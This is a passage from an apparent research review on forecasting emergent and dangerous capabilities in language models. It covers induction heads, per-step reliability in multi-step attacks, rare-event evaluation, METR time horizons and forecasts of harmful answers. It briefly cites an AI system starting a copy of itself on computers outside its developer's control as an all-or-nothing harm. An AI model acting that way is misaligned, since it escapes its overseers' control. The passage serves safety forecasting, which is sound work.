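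Language models also learn under different conditions. They usually see each text only about once, so they have no long period of rereading material they have already memorised (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, 2025). Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a looser equivalent of grokking in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They tested checkpoints on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, using the model's exposure to the relevant phrases in place of the usual split between practised and unseen examples. They found delayed generalisation in five grammatical phenomena. But Barez and colleagues note that no study has shown that the numerical findings from grokking carry over to large-scale training.

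*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes a change that is better evidence because it happens in ordinary language models. The change involves attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds the last place where the current token appeared and predicts the token that came after it. For example, a model that has read "Mrs Dursley" predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

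Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model learns from the text in its context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token from its loss on the 50th. The difference stayed below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. In terms of probability, the model's advantage on the later token grew from less than 16% to roughly 50%. Induction heads formed during the same period. Some predictions became worse. For example, at the first mention of "Mrs Potter" in a Harry Potter book, the models wrongly predicted another "Dursley".

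Exact-match scoring can't explain this jump, because the measure is a difference between two losses. The researchers also had evidence that induction heads caused it, at least in small models. Single-layer networks normally can't form these heads and don't show the improvement, but it appeared when the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form them. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the learning from context disappeared. For the largest models they had only a correlation, based on about 15 checkpoints.

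Lu and colleagues attributed the emergent abilities of 2022 to this same general skill, learning from examples in the prompt. Induction heads alone cannot explain those abilities, because models of very different sizes gained about the same amount from context at about the same point in training. In the 2022 graphs, large models succeeded where small ones failed.

The change affected the whole model but appeared as only a small bump on the graph of overall loss. Barez and colleagues describe a theory of why such events are hard to see in the loss. A model may learn many separate skills, each abruptly, but it learns the common ones early and the rare ones late, so thousands of small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve.

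In later experiments that Barez and colleagues summarise, many individual heads developed gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp induction-head jump. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a simplified network, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times longer.

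In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a similar change in a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned to write Shakespeare letter by letter. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to recognisable words, and several statistics about its vocabulary shifted together, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong argue that when several continuous measures shift at once, the model must have really reorganised. This is weaker evidence than that from induction heads, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, the same rule that produced apparent jumps in arithmetic. The statistics also all describe the same generated words, so their agreement adds little evidence.

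### Progress inside the network before the jump

A jump in performance would be less worrying if something inside the network changed steadily beforehand. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found such a change in a small network that learned addition modulo 113. They analysed the trained network and worked out that it turns each number into rotations around a circle, combines the rotations, and reads off the sum, much as one adds hours on a clock face. It does this at five frequencies, or speeds of rotation.

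Because the researchers knew the method, they could use two measures to track how far it had developed at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five frequencies in its output, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training problems when they delete those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

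| Phase | Passes through the training data | Loss on unseen problems | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | The five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | The network sheds its memorised answers |

The general method had therefore been growing for some 8,000 passes before it showed in the test results. The jump came late because the memorised answers were still interfering. These faded only because of weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's parameters.

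The result is encouraging for early warning in principle, but it was of little practical use in 2023. The researchers learned which five frequencies to watch by reverse-engineering a network that had already made the jump. They also said they could not predict when a jump would come. Their analysis took a great deal of manual work for one artificial task, and larger models use many more mechanisms at once.

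Researchers have since found internal changes that precede capability gains in language models too. Barez and colleagues mention attention patterns that track grammar, which appear before scores on a grammar test improve, and circuits for recalling facts, which form while factual knowledge is still on a plateau. But they report that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers identified the warning sign in a trained model and then searched for it in earlier checkpoints.

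Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small transformers would learn to copy repeated sequences. Induction heads, which do this copying, depend on a simpler head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the simpler head as a warning sign. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, it formed a median of 975 training steps before the copying ability appeared. The best rule based on training loss gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then applied the forecasting rule to new runs without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

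Howe also tried to make the alarm fail. Howe designed 10 runs in which the ability could not develop, using a language where the simpler head was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all 10. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed these false alarms and kept the advance warning. The fixed delay of 975 steps did not hold when Howe changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A proportional rule held up better. The ability arrived after about 1.19 times as many training steps as the alarm.

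More general signals, which require no knowledge of the skill, have been less reliable. One is the overall size of a network's parameters, which falls before grokking. It gave useful warnings in Howe's ordinary runs, but none when Howe altered the training to hold that size steady.

Howe could choose a good alarm because Olsson and colleagues had analyzed induction heads in detail four years earlier. Nobody can yet do such an analysis of a dangerous ability that no model has. Barez and colleagues describe the forecasting of safety-relevant abilities as underdeveloped. A developer might train a small model to have the ability and study how it forms, but would then have to assume that a larger model will learn it the same way.

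## Harms that need every step to succeed

Even if researchers found a measure that rises steadily while a dangerous ability is still forming, a forecaster would also need to know how that measure relates to the harm. Hackers who want to black out a city have to enter the utility's network, find the control system, obtain permission to operate it and send the right commands. If they fail at the last step, there is no blackout. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares tasks like this to jumping a hurdle. An athlete's jumps get gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

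### A chain of 32 steps

Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps, and a single failure ends the attempt. If a model has the same chance p of completing each step, its chance of completing the whole attack is p^32. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* applied the same formula to long answers, with tokens in place of steps.

| Reliability on each step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
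|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 0.1% | 3% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| At least one success in 20 attempts | 2% | 50% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Someone who counted only completed attacks would see about one success in 1,260 attempts when each step is 80% reliable, and about one in 29 when each step is 90% reliable. Most of the improvement in the steps' reliability happens while completed attacks are still rare.

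The attack has an even chance of success when the model's reliability is 97.9% per step. Near that point, a small error in the reliability estimate greatly changes the forecast. An estimate one percentage point too low would lead to a predicted success rate of 36%, and an estimate one point too high would lead to 69%. Miscounting the steps causes similarly large errors. At 95% reliability, the model would complete a chain of 16 steps 44% of the time and a chain of 64 steps only 4% of the time.

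*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest chain that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s, which is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the model's reliability on each step. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a model's score on single steps, so progress would seem to have stalled even though the model could complete chains ten times as long.

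Reliability can improve quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons doubled about every seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a simple rule, in which the model has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, fits the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this rule, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and doubling a model's time horizon means halving its failure rate per minute. If the failure rate per step on the 32-step attack also halved every seven months, reliability per step would rise from 90% to 97.5% in 14 months, and the chance of completing the whole attack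 would rise from 3% to 44%.

Larger training runs alone would probably not produce gains that fast. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate from standard scaling laws that halving a model's error takes about 90 times as much training computation. Developers did not increase their computation 90-fold every seven months. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the improvement came from other sources, such as better algorithms and post-training.

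### Repeated attempts and small tests

An attacker can try more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability P, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. At 90% reliability per step, P is 3.4%, and twenty attempts produce at least one success about half the time. Twenty attempts therefore lower the per-step reliability needed for an even chance of success from 97.9% to 90%. Because this threshold depends on how many attempts an attacker can make, it can't be found by testing the model alone.

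Small tests easily miss success rates of this size. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 failed runs in a row.

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, one agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions solved seven of those tasks at least once, which could easily be mistaken for a new ability. But an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing all eight runs, so the study did not attribute these successes to the modifications.

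### Measuring very small success rates

The obvious remedy is to run many more attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method in which a model keeps generating answers to a question until one or two pass. If the second pass comes on the 40,000th answer, the estimated success rate is 2 in 40,000, or 0.005%. The researchers gave up on a question after about 100,000 answers. Some small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 tries, and their success rates rose steadily with model size.

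The researchers could fit a curve because the measured success rates were now small numbers instead of zeros. They assumed the success rate equals exp(−cN^−α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion.

| Test | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
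| Writing code (first set of training data) | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Writing code (second set) | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates (second set) | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Naming a film from emoji (second set) | 0.31% | 0.26% |

The best of these forecasts was off by 0.05% of the true value and the worst by 19%. Even the worst would be a useful warning about an ability that ordinary tests score at zero. However, the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest and still failed at least 94% of the time, so the experiment did not test whether the forecasts hold once the success rate starts to rise steeply.

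The formula also failed on five of eight tasks that Hu and colleagues tried, all of which require a model to learn an unusual pattern from examples. On those five, performance improved faster and faster relative to the formula. They call this "accelerated emergence" and suspect that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, with a better one taking over as the model grows. They tested this explanation only loosely, but if it is right, a curve fitted to small models would track the wrong mechanism and the forecast would be too low.

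PassUntil also needs an easy way to check every answer, and it does not work on multiple-choice questions, where a model can soon pass by guessing. It suits short programs better than attacks that take hours to attempt.

Testers can save effort by scoring the steps separately. In the "milestone method" that Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, testers divide a task into stages, start the model at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and combine the success rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared the method's estimates with 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. When a run counted only if the model passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's margin of error on one task. When any run with the right final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the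 margin on seven, because models had found routes that the milestones left out. The estimates were consistently too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating.

Højmark and colleagues found a larger bias in another method. At each step, a human expert picks the best of several actions the model suggests, and the tester then lowers the estimate to account for the help. The formula at least halves the estimate at every assisted step, even if the expert always takes the model's first suggestion. After 32 assisted steps, the estimated success rate of a model that needed no help would be below one in four billion.

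The strength of the evidence from repeated failures also depends on how much progress an attacker loses with each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a record in which a model failed all ten trials at each of four milestones. It calculates that, if every failure sends the model back to the start, this record is enough to show that the risk of completing the task stays below 1% for 169 attempts at single milestones. If the model keeps its progress, the same record is enough for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that there is no other route to completing the task and that the states testers prepare are no harder than those a model would reach by itself.

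Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied rare bad answers rather than long tasks, extrapolating from small tests to large numbers of requests. They estimated each request's probability of drawing out a harmful answer, even when the model normally refused. The highest probability rose in a regular pattern as they added requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, so attackers who learn from each refusal could succeed more often than forecast.

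### Does a smooth measure provide a warning?

There is a good case that tracking a model's reliability on each step makes a sudden rise in completed attacks predictable. Someone who knows that an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, can work out in advance that a model will have an even chance of completing it at 97.9% reliability per step. If last year's models managed 80% and this year's manage 90%, that person can see the danger approaching, while the later surge will surprise people who counted only completed attacks.

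Windows on Theory objects that people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. Without a list of steps, a forecaster does not know what to measure, how many steps must go right or how precise the measurements need to be.

Even when a model is given the steps, its score depends on whether it gets partial credit. In *StepBench* (2026), a test of everyday procedures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to put shuffled steps in the right order. With nine or more steps, it got the whole order right 33% of the time but averaged 77% with partial credit. The stricter score may exaggerate the failures, because some steps can be swapped without spoiling the plan.

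These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The optimistic one holds if somebody knows the steps that lead to the harm, and the objection is that often nobody does. Security teams have reconstructed many past intrusions step by step, so measuring capability at each step could give real warning of similar attacks, but much less warning of an unprecedented harm. Some prediction may still be possible in cases between these extremes. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that used simpler tasks to predict performance on harder ones, and found emergent abilities more difficult to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

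When testing is inexpensive, measuring current reliability precisely is much easier than predicting next year's reliability with the same accuracy. About 800 trials are enough to measure a reliability near 97.9% to within one percentage point.

### Where real attempts depart from the chain

In practice, the steps are not independent. Every step is easier on a badly defended network, for example. Suppose half of all targets are weak, and a model completes each step 99% of the time against them and 81% of the time against the rest. Applying the average of 90% to every step gives a success rate of 3%, but the model would succeed against 36% of targets.

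Repeated attempts can also fail for a shared reason. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which models tried the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. In the extreme case, a model with a 3.4% success rate would always succeed against the same 3.4% of targets and never against the rest, so twenty attempts at one target would be no more likely to succeed than one.

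A single hard step may matter more than all the others. If a model has 99.9% reliability on 31 steps and 10% on the last, it completes the attack about 10% of the time. Calculating from its average reliability of 97% would wrongly give a success rate of 39%. Here the success rate rises in proportion to the model's reliability on the hard step, so it rises sharply only if that reliability does. Hu and colleagues prove that when all of a task's steps follow their scaling formula, gains on the easy steps speed up progress at first, but the hardest step eventually limits it.

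A model can sometimes do each step of a task but struggle to combine them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model learned to write chains of computer commands. With further training, its accuracy improved on chains of four to six commands even when it could already write each command correctly in isolation. Good scores on separate steps can therefore overstate a model's ability to complete the whole task, whereas the milestone method understated it.

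The assumption that one failure ends the attempt may matter most. At 80% reliability, the model in the example almost never completes the attack. If it can notice a failed step and retry it once, its reliability on each step rises to 96% and it completes the attack 27% of the time. With two retries per step, it succeeds 77% of the time. Getting better at noticing and repairing mistakes could therefore cause a large jump in the model's success rate, even if its first-try reliability on every step stayed the same.

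Evidence on how well models recover is mixed. Ord originally took the constant failure rate as a sign that AI agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao shows that METR's success curves cannot establish this decline, because the same curves would appear if the failure rate were constant within each task and some tasks were harder than others of the same length.

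The data are even less informative about very high reliability. METR found that models' time horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%, and had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons with confidence. According to Ord, two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizon estimates that differ by a factor of twenty.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes lead to further mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors on later ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not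 complete even four, while R1, the version trained to reason, could complete more than 100.

Defenders also respond to failed attempts. Suppose that each failure gives them a 30% chance of noticing the attacker and blocking all further attempts. Without this response, an attacker with a 3.4% chance of success per attempt would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. With it, the chance falls to about 11%, and planning more attempts barely raises it. This protection disappears if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target's software.

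### Which harms are all-or-nothing

The chain is a good model of harms with a decisive last step, such as a blackout, or an AI system starting a copy of itself on a computer its developer does not control. It fits poorly when partial successes also cause harm, as when an intruder who never reaches a company's most valuable database still steals its customers' addresses. Harm from fraud and manipulation builds up one victim at a time. Doubling the success rate roughly doubles the number of victims, so recorded harm follows the ability more closely, provided people use it. Some harms combine both patterns. Misleading a few thousand voters harms each of them, but changes who governs only if the election is close.

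For harms that build up, frequency alone can be misleading. Fogelson and colleagues suggest multiplying the frequency of misconduct by the damage from each instance, which may grow as models become more capable. If each year misconduct becomes half as common but each instance does three times as much damage, expected harm grows by 50% a year.

An attack that needs every step to succeed can still leave early evidence if someone records the failures. At 80% reliability per step, a model completes all 32 steps in fewer than one attempt in a thousand, but it gets through the first 16 in almost 3% of attempts. A register of failed intrusions that noted how far each one got could show the ability growing before any attack caused a blackout.

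## Forecasts made before the results were known

A researcher who already has the results can usually find a smooth curve that fits them. A forecast made in advance is a harder test of predictability, because it can fail. Several teams have published such forecasts about language models, and others have simulated them by withholding the larger models' results from their forecasting method. The forecasts have worked best for abilities that weaker models already showed to a small degree.

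### GPT-4's loss and coding ability

While training GPT-4, OpenAI forecast two of the model's results. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company extended the curve to predict the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

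GPT-4's developers also forecast its coding ability, using models with at most a thousandth of its computation. They predicted its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of problems that each require a short Python function. They assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate shrinks towards zero as a power of computation, which is nearly the formula Hu and colleagues used in PassUntil. For example, if a small model passes a typical problem 5% of the time, and each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the logarithm of that rate by 30%, the pass rate rises to 12%, 23% and 36% over the next three tenfold increases.

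GPT-4's developers set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded their forecasts before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one they plotted, was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that the model did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The problems OpenAI set aside matter most for early warning. Small models solved them so rarely that OpenAI could not estimate a pass rate to extrapolate from. A dangerous ability that small models almost never show would be hard to forecast for the same reason.

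OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed an earlier trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether someone was right to take a bet. If someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win, the right answer is still "no", because the bet loses $89 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the worked examples in the prompt are misleading, because the good bets in them always win and the bad bets always lose. A model can therefore wrongly learn that winning makes a bet wise. Earlier models had become worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have got even the direction of change wrong.

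### Predicting a skill before any model has it

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder case, in which every available model still scores at the level of guessing. They found that fine-tuning a weak model on a task lets it beat guessing at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage of training, than if it sees only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the rise earlier still. This suggested a way to forecast:

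1. Fine-tune many checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data from the task.
2. For each amount of data D, estimate the loss E at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit the curve E = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should gain the skill without fine-tuning.

They tried this on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of public models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and compared its predictions with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints of the small model to see how far ahead the method still worked. The table also shows how much time each lead would represent if developers doubled their training computation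 every six months.

| Benchmark | Longest lead in training computation | Equivalent lead time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 6 months |

A year's notice would help a safety team, but these forecasts are best cases. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though another made with less computation succeeded. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead of the GPT-4 coding forecast, which would give about five years' notice at the same pace. OpenAI's problem was easier because its small models could already solve some of the tasks.

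Snell and colleagues also made one forecast whose outcome nobody knew. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems on APPS, a difficult coding test. The researchers predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the prediction on.

The method can forecast an ability only after someone has named it, collected examples of it and trained a model on them. This is awkward for dangerous abilities, because a team that wanted to forecast hacking would have to teach models to hack. Snell and colleagues also suspect fine-tuning will be less informative about agents, which have to combine many skills.

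### Why many test scores resist a formula

Multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast. In 2024 Schaeffer, who had led the measurement rebuttal a year earlier, investigated why with a new team that included Schoelkopf. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* follows individual questions through each stage of scoring, for five model families and twelve benchmarks. A model first gives the correct answer some probability among everything it could write. Its grade then depends on how that probability compares with those of the other listed options.

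On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the probability assigned to the correct answer rose with training computation, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was divided by the total probability of the listed options, the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to about 40%. Accuracy tracked computation even less closely.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It gets the question right if it gives each of the others 20%, but wrong if it gives one of them 60%. A forecaster must therefore also predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question. These can differ by many orders of magnitude between models that give the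 correct option the same probability, and the differences don't cancel out over a whole test.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options. This weakens one of the hopes raised by the 2023 rebuttal, since a metric can make past results look smooth and still be a poor basis for a forecast.

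In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores followed a simple function of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, alternately rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or climbed in a steep S-shape. Noisy but steady improvement also counts as a failure to fit the function, so the remaining 61% is not the share of abilities that arrive as a surprise.

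Some of the failures come from the experimental setup. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in one study but followed a regular curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but did show one across a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may make more tasks predictable. For now, a forecaster has to check each task separately, because a good fit in one study may not hold in the next.

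Loss is a better guide to ability when developers keep the training data the same. Du and colleagues had found a match between loss and ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which this match also held across models with different designs and ways of splitting text into tokens. But all of those models were trained on the same data, and developers often change their data between generations.

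### METR's time horizon

Forecasters outside the leading companies rarely know a new model's loss or training data, so many extend trends over calendar time instead. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts from professionals in software, machine learning and security, who had about five years' experience on average. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names, take them seconds. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a financial program run thirty times faster. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful human times.

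Each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. For a model with a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the curve gives these rates:

| Task length for a human | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
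|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success rate | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long it works, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks and isn't even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to each project. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

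Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, although METR found similar growth in several of them. METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks a separate horizon for hacking.

### A faster trend and a test that ran out

The seven-month doubling time in METR's original study covered growth from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. METR also noted that o3 was above the trend and that growth might have sped up. In January 2026 METR expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The new doubling time was 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, because the old ones gave 165 days for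 the period since 2023. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at seven months.

Some forecasters attribute the faster growth to reinforcement learning that trains models to reason before they answer. On this view, developers could at first increase this training very quickly because it used a small share of their computing power, and growth should slow once it uses a large share. The dates fit this explanation loosely, since OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024, and METR's faster trend starts in 2023. The trend starts there because METR had not retested older models, not because it had found a turning point.

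The task lengths may explain part of the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the systems than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's new estimates, GPT-4's horizon was below four minutes, so some of the growth after 2023 was within this easier range, but o3 was already well past it, so later growth was not.

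Results since o3 allow a rough test of the two rates. From a horizon of about two hours in April 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about five and a half hours ten months later, and a four-month doubling time gives about eleven. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about twelve hours. That favours the faster rate, but not decisively, since the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

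The interval was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The other 26 times were estimates. METR (2026) examined how much the choice of method mattered:

- Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the Opus 4.6 estimate from twelve hours to about seven.
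- Correcting for errors in the human times might take off another 30%, though the size of this correction was very uncertain.

As a check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its performance better than it really was, yet the estimated horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

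METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, describes even the expanded test as nearly saturated. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test had followed the earlier growth well, but a sudden gain beyond 16 hours could go unmeasured.

### Forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance of a figure below 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above roughly 40. The record at the time was just under five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast in case growth had sped up.

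Opus 4.6 reached half the predicted figure within weeks. On 5 March, less than two months after making the forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative in another post on Planned Obsolescence. Cotra was a specialist who knew the trend and had already allowed for some acceleration. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months to go, even a seven-month doubling time would take the horizon from 12 hours to about 32, and a four-month one would take it to 68. Cotra now guessed that it would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

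Cotra had made the opposite error in earlier forecasts for 2025, overestimating progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after Cotra recorded the forecast, OpenAI announced o3, and the best score rose from about 2% to 24%. Because the errors went in both directions, it is hard to correct the next forecast by simply moving it up or down.

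Another forecast underestimated how much horizons vary with the kind of task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected horizons on software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times longer than on METR's tests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about twenty times longer, and possibly well over a hundred times. Someone relying on METR's figure alone would have greatly underestimated what agents could do on such tasks.

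Forecasting one benchmark from others may be easier than forecasting progress over time. On 7 April, before METR had published a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Donahue (2026) predicted a horizon of about 16 hours from the model's scores on other tests. The formula behind the prediction fitted 14 earlier reasoning models very closely. A month later, METR added an early version of Mythos to its results, in the same update as the notice about measurements above 16 hours. The test was too imprecise to show whether the prediction was close or too low. This kind of forecast also gives little warning, because somebody must already have built and tested the model.

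Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful for very long tasks. Unlike fixing a single bug, a project that would take one person several months usually consists of smaller pieces that different people can do at the same time. Agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects, with some agents planning the work and assigning the pieces. If so, a modest increase in the time horizon could suddenly let agents finish much larger projects. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a project well enough may itself take months.

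### Rare answers and large numbers of users

Forecasting is also useful once a model exists, because users will send it far more requests than its developer can test. For their forecasts of rare harmful answers, Jones and colleagues used extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest values in large samples. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. For one specific answer, the model's own token probabilities give p directly, however small it is.
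2. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of requests.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

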